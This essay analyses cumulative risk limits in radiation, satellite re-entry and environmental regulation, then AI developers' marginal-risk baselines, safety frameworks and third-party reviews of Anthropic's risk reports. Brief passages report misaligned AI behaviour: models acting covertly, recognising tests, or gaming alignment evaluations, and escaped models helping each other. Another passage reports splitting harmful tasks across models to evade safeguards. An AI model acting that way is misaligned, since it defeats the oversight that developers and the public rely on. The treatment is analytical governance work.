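The American radiation limit is weaker than it looks because it applies to each licensed operation separately. The NRC sets the same figure for the public as the international commission, 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year, but someone who lives beside two licensees could in principle receive 200. A separate EPA rule from the 1970s partly addresses this by limiting the combined dose from most of the nuclear fuel industry to 25 millirem.

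Another requirement, that licensees keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), has done much to keep doses down. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that operators must keep trying to reduce doses even when they are already below the limit. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero.

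The limit for radiation workers is 5 rem a year, far more than most of them receive. According to the NRC, officials set it in 1991 to give these workers roughly the same risk of death as people in industries without radiation. On the linear model, 1 rem carries about a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, so a worker who received the full 5 rem would have about a 1-in-400 chance from that year's dose alone. About 1 in 30,000 workers in the United States dies on the job each year. The risk to radiation workers is similar to that in other industries only because most of them receive so much less than the limit.

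In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits. The commission kept the model in its response, a proposed rule published on 15 July 2026. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the order criticised the model as lacking a sound scientific basis. The NRC answered that the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is certainly safe. In 2021 it had rejected three petitions to abandon the model. Some of their arguments relied on the idea that small doses are good for people.

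The proposal would remove ALARA, however. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, set out what would replace it, a "graded approach" with more protective measures as doses get closer to the limit. The public limit would stay at 100 millirem, but several things below and above it would change:

- The constraint on radioactive releases would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Licensees above it would have to report their releases and consider corrective measures that are worth the cost.
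- Licensees could leave projected public doses below 25 millirem unanalysed. At or above that, they could compare the cost of more protection with about $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people).
- Licensees could apply for a higher public limit case by case, without the present cap of 500 millirem.

Four sites at the new constraint would together give a shared neighbour 100 millirem, compared with ten at the old one. If each of the four were just below 25 millirem, that neighbour could receive almost the full public limit without any site having analysed the dose. Few people live near four such sites, so the effect would be small for most. But if the United States builds many small reactors near towns and factories, more people will live near several nuclear sites.

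*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" and was not lowering the bar on safety. The complaint about ambiguity has some merit. The NRC found that companies differ widely in what they spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend much more than its benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem. On the linear model, that benchmark is about $10 million for each fatal cancer avoided. When a company spends many times that, the money could probably save more lives elsewhere, but only if someone redirected it.

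The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objects that the NRC's draft analysis treated increased exposure as a benefit and never calculated the increase. The NRC expects the rule to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. If the harm is valued at $5,200 per person-rem, about 2,000 extra person-rem a year would offset those savings. That is the total if 133,000 people each received an extra 15 millirem, the amount by which the constraint would rise. On the linear model, it would cause about one fatal cancer a year. Whether doses would rise that much depends on how operators behave once nobody requires them to reduce doses further.

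Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August. On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule on using test data from government demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations completed under the order, so the radiation rule was probably still pending then. The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using ALARA.

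### Ten thousand satellites

American regulators limit the risk from each satellite that falls out of orbit, but not the total risk from all of them. Parts of an old satellite may survive re-entry and hit someone. Since 2001, American guidelines have said that the chance of a re-entry injuring or killing a person on the ground should be below 1 in 10,000. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites, applies this limit to each spacecraft.

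| Re-entries at the limit | Expected casualties | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |

In 2001 a limit for each spacecraft was reasonable, because few came down in a year. Companies now plan constellations of thousands of satellites, each designed to work for only several years. Congress asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, how this would affect the risk. The FAA's *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) put the expected number of casualties on the ground at 0.07 for 2021 and 0.6 for 2035. The 2035 figure is equivalent to about one person injured or killed every two years. The projection assumed that companies would complete 12 proposed constellations and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites would reach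 the ground. It also included a 0.0007 chance of falling debris bringing down an aircraft in 2035.

More than 85% of the projected risk came from SpaceX's Starlink launches. In a letter dated 9 October 2023, SpaceX called the claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. The company said its satellites burn up completely. SpaceNews reported that 358 of them had come down by then, with no reports of debris on the ground.

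SpaceX disputed the FAA's estimate of the risk from each satellite, but not its method of adding those risks together. The FAA had already said that the rise in risk would be minimal if Starlink satellites left no debris. Removing Starlink's 85% share from its projection leaves about 0.09 casualties a year, close to the 2021 figure. But the record of 358 re-entries was weak evidence that the satellites leave no debris. Most debris falls into the sea or on empty land, and even if every satellite had carried the full 1-in-10,000 risk, there would have been a 96% chance that nobody was hurt. SpaceX later acknowledged that a 2.5-kilogram piece of aluminium found on a Canadian farm in 2024 came from one of its satellites. Its claim that they burn up "completely" was therefore too strong, though one fragment doesn't show that the FAA's projection was right.

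The FAA also suggests that individual risk is a better measure than total risk, because casualties are so rare, and puts the individual risk at 1 in 13 billion for 2021. (Dividing its total for that year among about 8 billion people gives about 1 in 110 billion; the published figure fits 2035 much better.) But as with the collider at Brookhaven, a tiny risk to each person can add up to many deaths. Even with sixty expected deaths a year, each person's risk would be below 1 in 100 million.

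Government guidelines now advise operators of large constellations to limit their cumulative risk as well, but set no numerical limit. When the FCC asked whether it should regulate the total, operators of large constellations generally preferred a limit for each spacecraft, while other commenters preferred a cumulative limit. The FCC had not adopted a cumulative limit at the time of the FAA's report.

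Reactors could run into the same arithmetic. The NRC's trial policy of 1983 said that the chance of a large core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The final policy left that number out, but the NRC has continued to use a similar benchmark. The 2025 order aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. If every reactor were exactly at the benchmark, the chance of at least one core melt somewhere in the country would depend on how many reactors supplied that power:

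| Fleet | Reactors | Yearly chance of a core melt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigawatts from 1-gigawatt reactors | 100 | 1% |
| 400 gigawatts from 1-gigawatt reactors | 400 | 4% |
| 400 gigawatts, the added 300 from 100-megawatt reactors | 3,100 | 27% |

The last row exaggerates the danger, because a small reactor contains less radioactive material and designers of new reactors aim well below the benchmark. But they do so by choice, and a limit on each reactor doesn't require them to aim lower as the fleet grows.

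### Environmental review after 2025

Until recently, American federal agencies had a general duty to consider such totals. The National Environmental Policy Act requires them to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to count a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, because minor actions could together have a significant effect. This duty never set a limit on the total, so an agency could find that a tenth dam would ruin a river and approve it anyway, as long as it had published the finding.

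The first Trump administration removed the requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump told the council to propose rescinding its regulations. The council withdrew them that April and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. It advised agencies to study effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", the law's own phrase, whether or not they are called cumulative. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a Utah railway that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells the railway would serve.

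American agencies may therefore still add up the effects of many projects, but no government-wide regulation defines cumulative effects or tells agencies to assess them. Each agency decides through its own procedures, within what the law and the courts require. The change also affects projects that skip detailed review. The 1978 regulations let agencies exempt kinds of action that had no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". Congress's 2023 definition requires only that a kind of action normally has no significant effect. The NRC (2026) updated its list of exemptions in April and at the same time finalised a general environmental statement for new reactors. One statement covering many reactors could be a good place to count their combined effects, but it could also let every applicant cite the same finding that one reactor does little harm.

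### The case against a total budget

The usual objection to budgets is that nobody knows all the sources. A regulator who divides a total among ten industries will have left out five if there are fifteen. The FAA, for instance, has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries, so an American budget for re-entries would leave out some of the debris that falls on Americans. The drinking-water rule handles this problem quite well. The regulators did not know how much nickel people got from other sources, so they allotted water a fifth of the total and reserved the rest. A reserve can be too small, but a limit that ignores other sources in effect reserves nothing for them.

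Disputes over shares are harder to avoid. The FAA lists some questions that a yearly limit on re-entry risk would raise. Should the first applicants get what they ask for until the budget runs out, or should everyone who applies in a year get an equal part? Should a satellite count in the year of its launch or the year it comes down, which is hard to predict? Any answer will favour somebody. But a limit on each satellite also allocates risk, without a decision that anyone can challenge. It lets a company with 10,000 satellites impose 10,000 times as much risk as a company with one.

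Suppose the limit on total risk were 0.1 expected casualties a year. If each re-entry carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of a casualty, that would allow 1,000 re-entries. An operator who wanted 10,000 would have to reduce the risk of each to 1 in 100,000, perhaps by steering satellites into the ocean, which the FAA calls the most effective way to protect people. If the limit applied only to each satellite, the operator would not have this reason to reduce the risk.

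Budgets can also protect incumbents. If existing firms hold the whole allowance, a newcomer with a safer product can't enter until one of them leaves. America's acid rain programme partly eased this problem by letting plants trade permits. A 1990 law eventually capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year. The EPA gave nearly all the permits to existing plants for free and held back a small share for auction. New plants had to buy permits, which gave the old ones an advantage, but old plants that could cut emissions cheaply could profit by selling them permits. Emissions were below the cap by 2007. Regulators could reduce the advantage further by auctioning every permit or letting permits expire.

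Trading allowances works for sulphur because one ton does roughly the same harm as another, although the harm depends partly on where the wind carries it. Trading would work badly for risks that fall on different people. If a chemical plant in one town sold its allowance to a plant in another, the national total would stay the same, but the second town would be in more danger.

A fixed limit on total risk also doesn't account for benefits. A full risk cup would exclude a pesticide that could prevent a famine unless the EPA removed something less useful, just as the ceiling left no room for a vaccine. The best solution is to let an authority raise the limit openly, for a stated reason, rather than let the total rise through approvals that each look too small to matter.

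### What a budget for catastrophes would need

People can measure exposure to radiation, nickel or pesticides and add it up across sources. A dosimeter records millirem whether they come from a hospital or a reactor. No such instrument exists for the yearly chance of a global catastrophe. If the limit on the total were 1 in 10,000 a year (about 1% a century) and ten technologies shared it equally, each would be allowed 1 in 100,000 a year. Checking that from experience would take at least many thousands of years, so the limits would depend on calculations that might be wrong. For AI, even the methods are unsettled. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most capable systems.

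The risk budget would also have to count each technology's effect on other risks. A technology that carries little danger of its own but makes war or an engineered pandemic more likely should use up part of the budget, and one that makes them less likely should restore some of it. The pesticide law offers a limited precedent, because it requires the EPA to consider together chemicals that do the same kind of damage. Officials would need a similar rule for technologies that different agencies or countries regulate.

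Someone would then need the power to refuse applicants once the budget was full. The EPA has that power over pesticides sold in the United States, but no authority has it over a technology that any of several countries could develop. A catastrophe in one of those countries could kill people in all of them. They would have to agree on the total and the shares, and reserve part of the total for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

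The existing schemes also leave time to correct mistakes. The EPA could end household uses of chlorpyrifos after years of sales, and American employers must monitor workers who are likely to receive more than 10% of the radiation limit. A budget for catastrophes would need a similar early trigger, because regulators could not wait for the harm before acting. They might, for example, agree in advance which kinds of near miss would reduce a technology's share of the budget, and require its operators to report them.

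## What AI companies measure their models' risk against

No authority sets a limit on the total catastrophic risk from AI, so developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of them consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. Their baselines differ, and several developers have included competitors' models in theirs.

### Why companies look at what a model adds

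The idea became prominent in AI policy through an argument about open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. An open model that explains how to grow a pathogen adds little danger if people can find equally good instructions with a search engine. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took up the argument in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposed that analysts first establish how large a risk was without open models and how well existing defences dealt with it, and then assess how much the models added. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper found that existing research was not enough to show how much open models added to the risk.

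This approach isolates the harm that a release adds. A regulator who blocks a model prevents only that added harm, so that is the harm to weigh against the model's benefits. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) add in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, the AI policy term for total risk.

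Suppose researchers ask 100 volunteers to plan how to produce a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Fifty have only the internet, and five of them succeed. The other fifty also have the model, and ten succeed. The model has doubled the success rate, and the researchers can learn this without knowing how many people would try to make a weapon.

Companies do need to know the number of attempts to say how much risk the model adds. If one group tries in a century, the model adds 0.1 expected successes, and if a hundred groups try, it adds ten. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies state the increase in absolute terms. This is a good rule, since a doubling can add almost any amount of risk, but it is much less convenient because companies have to estimate the number of attempts, which they could ignore when reporting only the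 doubling.

### A world without AI models and a world full of them

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

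The choice can change the result a great deal. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack depends as follows on what attackers can use (the figures are invented):

| What attackers can use | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| The technology of 2023 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The AI models now available | 8 in 1,000 |
| Those models and a new one | 9 in 1,000 |

The risk has risen by 8 in 1,000 (800%) from the pre-AI baseline, but by only 1 in 1,000 (12.5%) from the post-AI baseline. The post-AI baseline gives a smaller percentage both because less of the danger counts as new and because the analyst divides that increase by a larger starting risk. Stating the increase in absolute terms corrects only for the second effect.

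Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. A developer who always compares a new model with the latest ones is doing what the panel did when it updated its baseline after each of 24 technologies. A competitor's model also usually stays in use after the new one is released, unlike an old train that a new one replaces.

The pre-AI baseline has a weakness too. It attributes the danger from all the earlier models to the newest one, though blocking the new model would lower the risk only from 9 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. AI has raised the risk by 8 in 1,000 since 2023, but it would be a mistake to report that increase as the effect of one company's decision.

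### What the companies wrote

By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they would assess and reduce severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These are the versions they examined:

| Company and version | What it compared a model with | What could follow |
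|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival model past a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival model with "high" or "critical" capability and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI could adjust its own, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar capability with weaker security | It might change its recommended security level |
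| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | A model counted as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open models | The comparison affected its rating of the model |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | The comparison affected whether a model reached a threshold |

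Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this to any case where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction in 2025. In February it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September.

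OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a model, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also stay more protective than the rival and share information to prove it. Being more protective than the rival is a weak condition by itself, because a company that blocks a tenth of dangerous requests is more protective than a rival that blocks none. Any meaningful limit on the added risk therefore has to come mainly from the condition about overall risk.

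Suppose two companies release models that would each enable the same attack. Taken literally, Meta's test would count neither model as critical, because the other would still make the attack possible. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, treats safety and security separately. Williams and colleagues think it lets a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft. That makes sense, since a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. They find it less clear whether a company may use a competitor's model to justify weaker safety measures, such as looser filters on what users can ask.

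### Three steps to weaker safeguards

A company that lowers its safeguards because of a competitor has to establish that the competitor's model is really that capable, that its safeguards are really weaker, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the frameworks don't explain how companies would establish any of this.

AI companies find it hard to judge the risk of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections although it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company knows far less about a rival's model, and published results may come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do.

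Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because companies keep some of them secret and testing a model doesn't reveal them all. Commercial pressure encourages a company to overestimate a rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards, and either mistake may lead it to lower its own safeguards when it shouldn't.

Suppose the company gets both judgements right and the two models are equally capable. According to Williams and colleagues, the total risk from misuse would then stay the same if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together.

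Switching matters a great deal. Imagine that 1,000 people ask a popular model for help with an attack, and that a rival's equally capable model would help anyone who asked. The popular model blocks 99% of the requests, but its maker is thinking of blocking only 60%. The number of people who get help depends on how many of those who are refused go to the rival:

| Share of refused users who switch | Helped if 99% blocked | Helped if 60% blocked | Increase |
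|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 400 | 390 |
| 50% | 505 | 700 | 195 |
| 90% | 901 | 940 | 39 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The argument for weaker safeguards holds fully only in the bottom row. If nine in ten switch, the increase is small compared with the total, but 39 more people get help with an attack. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases but not all, because open models can be awkward to run and some attackers won't know which model is the riskiest.

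The condition about using both models together is the least likely to hold. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that two models can enable harm that neither would enable alone. Someone can divide a harmful task into pieces, giving the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a strong, well-protected model and the openly harmful ones to a weaker model without protections.

Accidents depend on how many people use a model, not on whether attackers switch models. Suppose a chatbot with strong safeguards gives dangerous health advice once in ten million conversations, and one with weak safeguards does so once in a million. A small company with weak safeguards has 100 million conversations a year and causes 100 cases. A large company with strong safeguards has 900 million and causes 90. If the large company weakened its safeguards to match, it would cause 900 cases, and the total would rise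 from 190 to 1,000. Its strong safeguards prevent those 810 extra cases however weak the small company's are.

For loss of control over AI, Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay the same. If one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could roughly double that chance, and two escaped models might also help each other.

Even if companies get every assessment right, small increases in risk can add up, and standards could fall suddenly if one company abandoned its safeguards and others followed to avoid losing customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

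### Anthropic's two kinds of risk

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to account for what its competitors do. It had previously promised safeguards that would bring the absolute risk from its own models down to acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that society's safety depends on all developers, and that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On 2 December Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, as current.

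*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the old promise was always conditional because it had an escape clause. But under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and would lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It hasn't lowered its existing protections.

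Anthropic uses more than one baseline in the same policy. To decide whether a model could help a well-funded team make a new kind of biological weapon, it asks whether the team would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists, for example if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. This baseline is close to a pre-AI one. When deciding whether to go ahead, Anthropic allows a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other companies' systems unavoidably pose.

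The company limits this argument in several ways. Every three to six months, it must report publicly on the absolute risk from each kind of threat that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from the industry is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in that justification, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

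These rules make the argument visible, which improves on a footnote that allows a company to lower its standards, but they don't set a level of total risk above which Anthropic must stop. A report could conclude that the risk from AI is unacceptably high and that the company will continue anyway. Williams and Freund worry that such a report would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause, but they prefer honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had passed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so expensive.

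Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
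| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |

The table omits the case of a close race in which one competitor is careless. None of these commitments requires a delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one. A single careless company can therefore release Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. Anthropic expects a pause by one company to do little good in this situation, but this is also when total risk is likely to be highest.

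One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

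*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company may therefore pause releases without having promised to, but competitors and the public can't base their plans on a decision it is free to reverse.

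### How hard an absolute claim is to support

A company that reports absolute risk can't excuse that risk by comparing itself with competitors, but it has to show that the risk is as low as it says. The section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The company lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

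*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company had also discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anyone who assessed the absolute risk during those months would have counted on protection that was partly missing.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's case on misalignment in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would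 detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. The company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their agreement is still useful evidence, but their main reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve, even if the company's safeguards stay the same.

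The pattern is similar for the risk that AI might speed up dangerous research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. A company can't use such evidence when deciding whether to release a model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated catastrophic risk as low, for the July models, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR much more non-public information for that review.

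Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra finds it hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for a few months ahead.

This favours marginal risk mostly for misuse, where researchers can compare people who have a model with people who don't. There is no similar experiment for loss of control. To say that a new model adds little to that risk because a rival's is just as dangerous, a company would have to assess both models, and it would have less information about the rival's.

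### Three developers

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same final disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%. With only two developers it would be 96%, so the third adds just 3.2 percentage points. The result is very different if each developer's chance is 1%:

| Developers | Total at 80% each | Added by the last one | Total at 1% each | Added by the last one |
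|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 96% | 16 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the danger from the other two. Those contributions add up to 9.6 points, but the total danger is 99.2%. The remaining 89.6 points don't appear in any developer's marginal risk, although the developers together cause all of them. If each developer's risk were only 1%, the contributions would add up to about 2.94 of the total 2.97 points, leaving almost nothing out. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable way to divide responsibility only when the dangers are small.

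The 3.2 points also look less trivial when compared with the chance of escaping disaster, which would rise fivefold, from 0.8% to 4%, if one of the three developers stopped.

Developers who use similar technology may fail for the same reason. If three developers' systems share one flaw that has an 80% chance of being fatal, the total risk is 80% whether one of them builds the system or all three do, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. A new entrant can also make the others hurry. Suppose two developers each carry an independent 10% risk, for a total of 19%, and a third makes everyone less careful, so that all three carry 15%. The total rises to about 39%, so the third developer adds nearly 20 points, more than the 15% risk from its own system.

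### An excuse or a reason to take part

Some critics think that appealing to marginal risk amounts to the excuse that "everyone else is doing it". They object that people don't normally accept this excuse from someone who endangers others, and that it treats other developers' behaviour as fixed when all the developers could agree to stop. A developer can also make each release look safer by making smaller improvements between releases, without lowering the total risk.

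Williams and colleagues give a legal example in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could say that better protection at their mine alone would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. Biologists sometimes reason that another laboratory adds little risk by studying a virus that many others already study, but they work under strict regulation.

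The best reply is that many people at AI companies think their company makes the future safer, and don't rely on this excuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's founders believed it could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. It would develop safety techniques that others could copy, and its responsible practices would attract staff, which would put pressure on competitors to match those practices.

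A variation on the three-developer example shows how this could work. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, all are equally likely to be first, and whoever is first decides everyone's fate. With two careless developers, each with a 10% chance of making its system safe, there is a 96% chance that at least one builds a superintelligence, so the risk of disaster is 90% of 96%, or 86.4%. Adding a third, equally careless developer raises the risk to about 89.3%. But if the third has a 50% chance of making its system safe, the total risk falls to about 76%, because the third will sometimes be first.

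On these assumptions, the careful newcomer improves the odds, and a critic who looks only at the danger from the newcomer's own system would miss that. But the standard for this is very low. The newcomer would reduce total risk as long as its chance of making a safe system was above about 19%, so it could have about an 81% chance of causing disaster if it came first. The calculation also assumes that the newcomer doesn't make the other developers hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and says Anthropic has tried to balance this against the greater influence it has as a leader.

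The comparison also leaves out the possibility that all three developers stop. If a single system is as dangerous as in this example, even a selfish developer should prefer that nobody builds one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but needs confidence that the others will too. The developers would then mainly need a way to check on one another. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help, but it requires "strong evidence" of what they are doing, which outsiders can rarely get.

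Critics of Anthropic doubt that its commitments are strong enough to make such cooperation likely. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give adequate assurances about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps a company respond to a reckless rival, but it also makes the company's restraint harder for a careful rival to count on.

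### Which baseline answers which question

The right baseline depends on who is deciding and what they can change:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| What would blocking one model achieve? | The future with it and without it, including other models that people could use instead |
| How much have AI models added to a danger since 2023? | All current models together against the technology of 2023 |
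| Has a company's product become more dangerous? | The new model against the company's previous one |
| What would a slowdown by every developer achieve? | A future in which all slow down against one in which none do |
| Is the danger acceptable? | Total risk against a limit that doesn't rise with each release |

In the invented example of an attack, the total yearly risk is 9 in 1,000 if the new model is released, including 8 in 1,000 that AI has added since 2023. Blocking the model would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000. A company could report all three figures, which would largely meet Alaga and Chen's recommendation that developers say which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors behind the risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, which no company can do alone.

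A company should also consider whether the baseline could change. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can withdraw it, so a realistic baseline has to include it. But a rival that runs its model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model at any time, and a regulator may be able to make it do so. A company that weakens its own safeguards because of such a rival may later find that the rival's model has become safer and that others now use the company's own model as the dangerous baseline.

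## How much AI adds to existing catastrophic risks

The attack whose yearly risk AI raised from 1 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 was an invented example, and nobody has figures that precise for a real catastrophe. Fossils give a fairly solid bound on the risk of natural extinction, but estimates for human-made dangers rest only on people's judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. Working out whether AI makes the world more dangerous overall requires using these estimates and guessing how AI will affect the other dangers.

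### Two hundred thousand years of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly rate of natural extinction is *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e<sup>−*μt*</sup>. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting this long, so the natural rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the rate is probably below that too. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, goes back about two million years, so the same 10% test gives a bound of 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the three bounds correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%.

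Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that survivorship bias loosens the bounds on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two in their simplest model. The bias arises because only a species that has survived can study its own fossils, so its long record may just be luck. But they argue that if extinction rates were high, the few lucky species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, and would look back on a short record. The bias becomes serious only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

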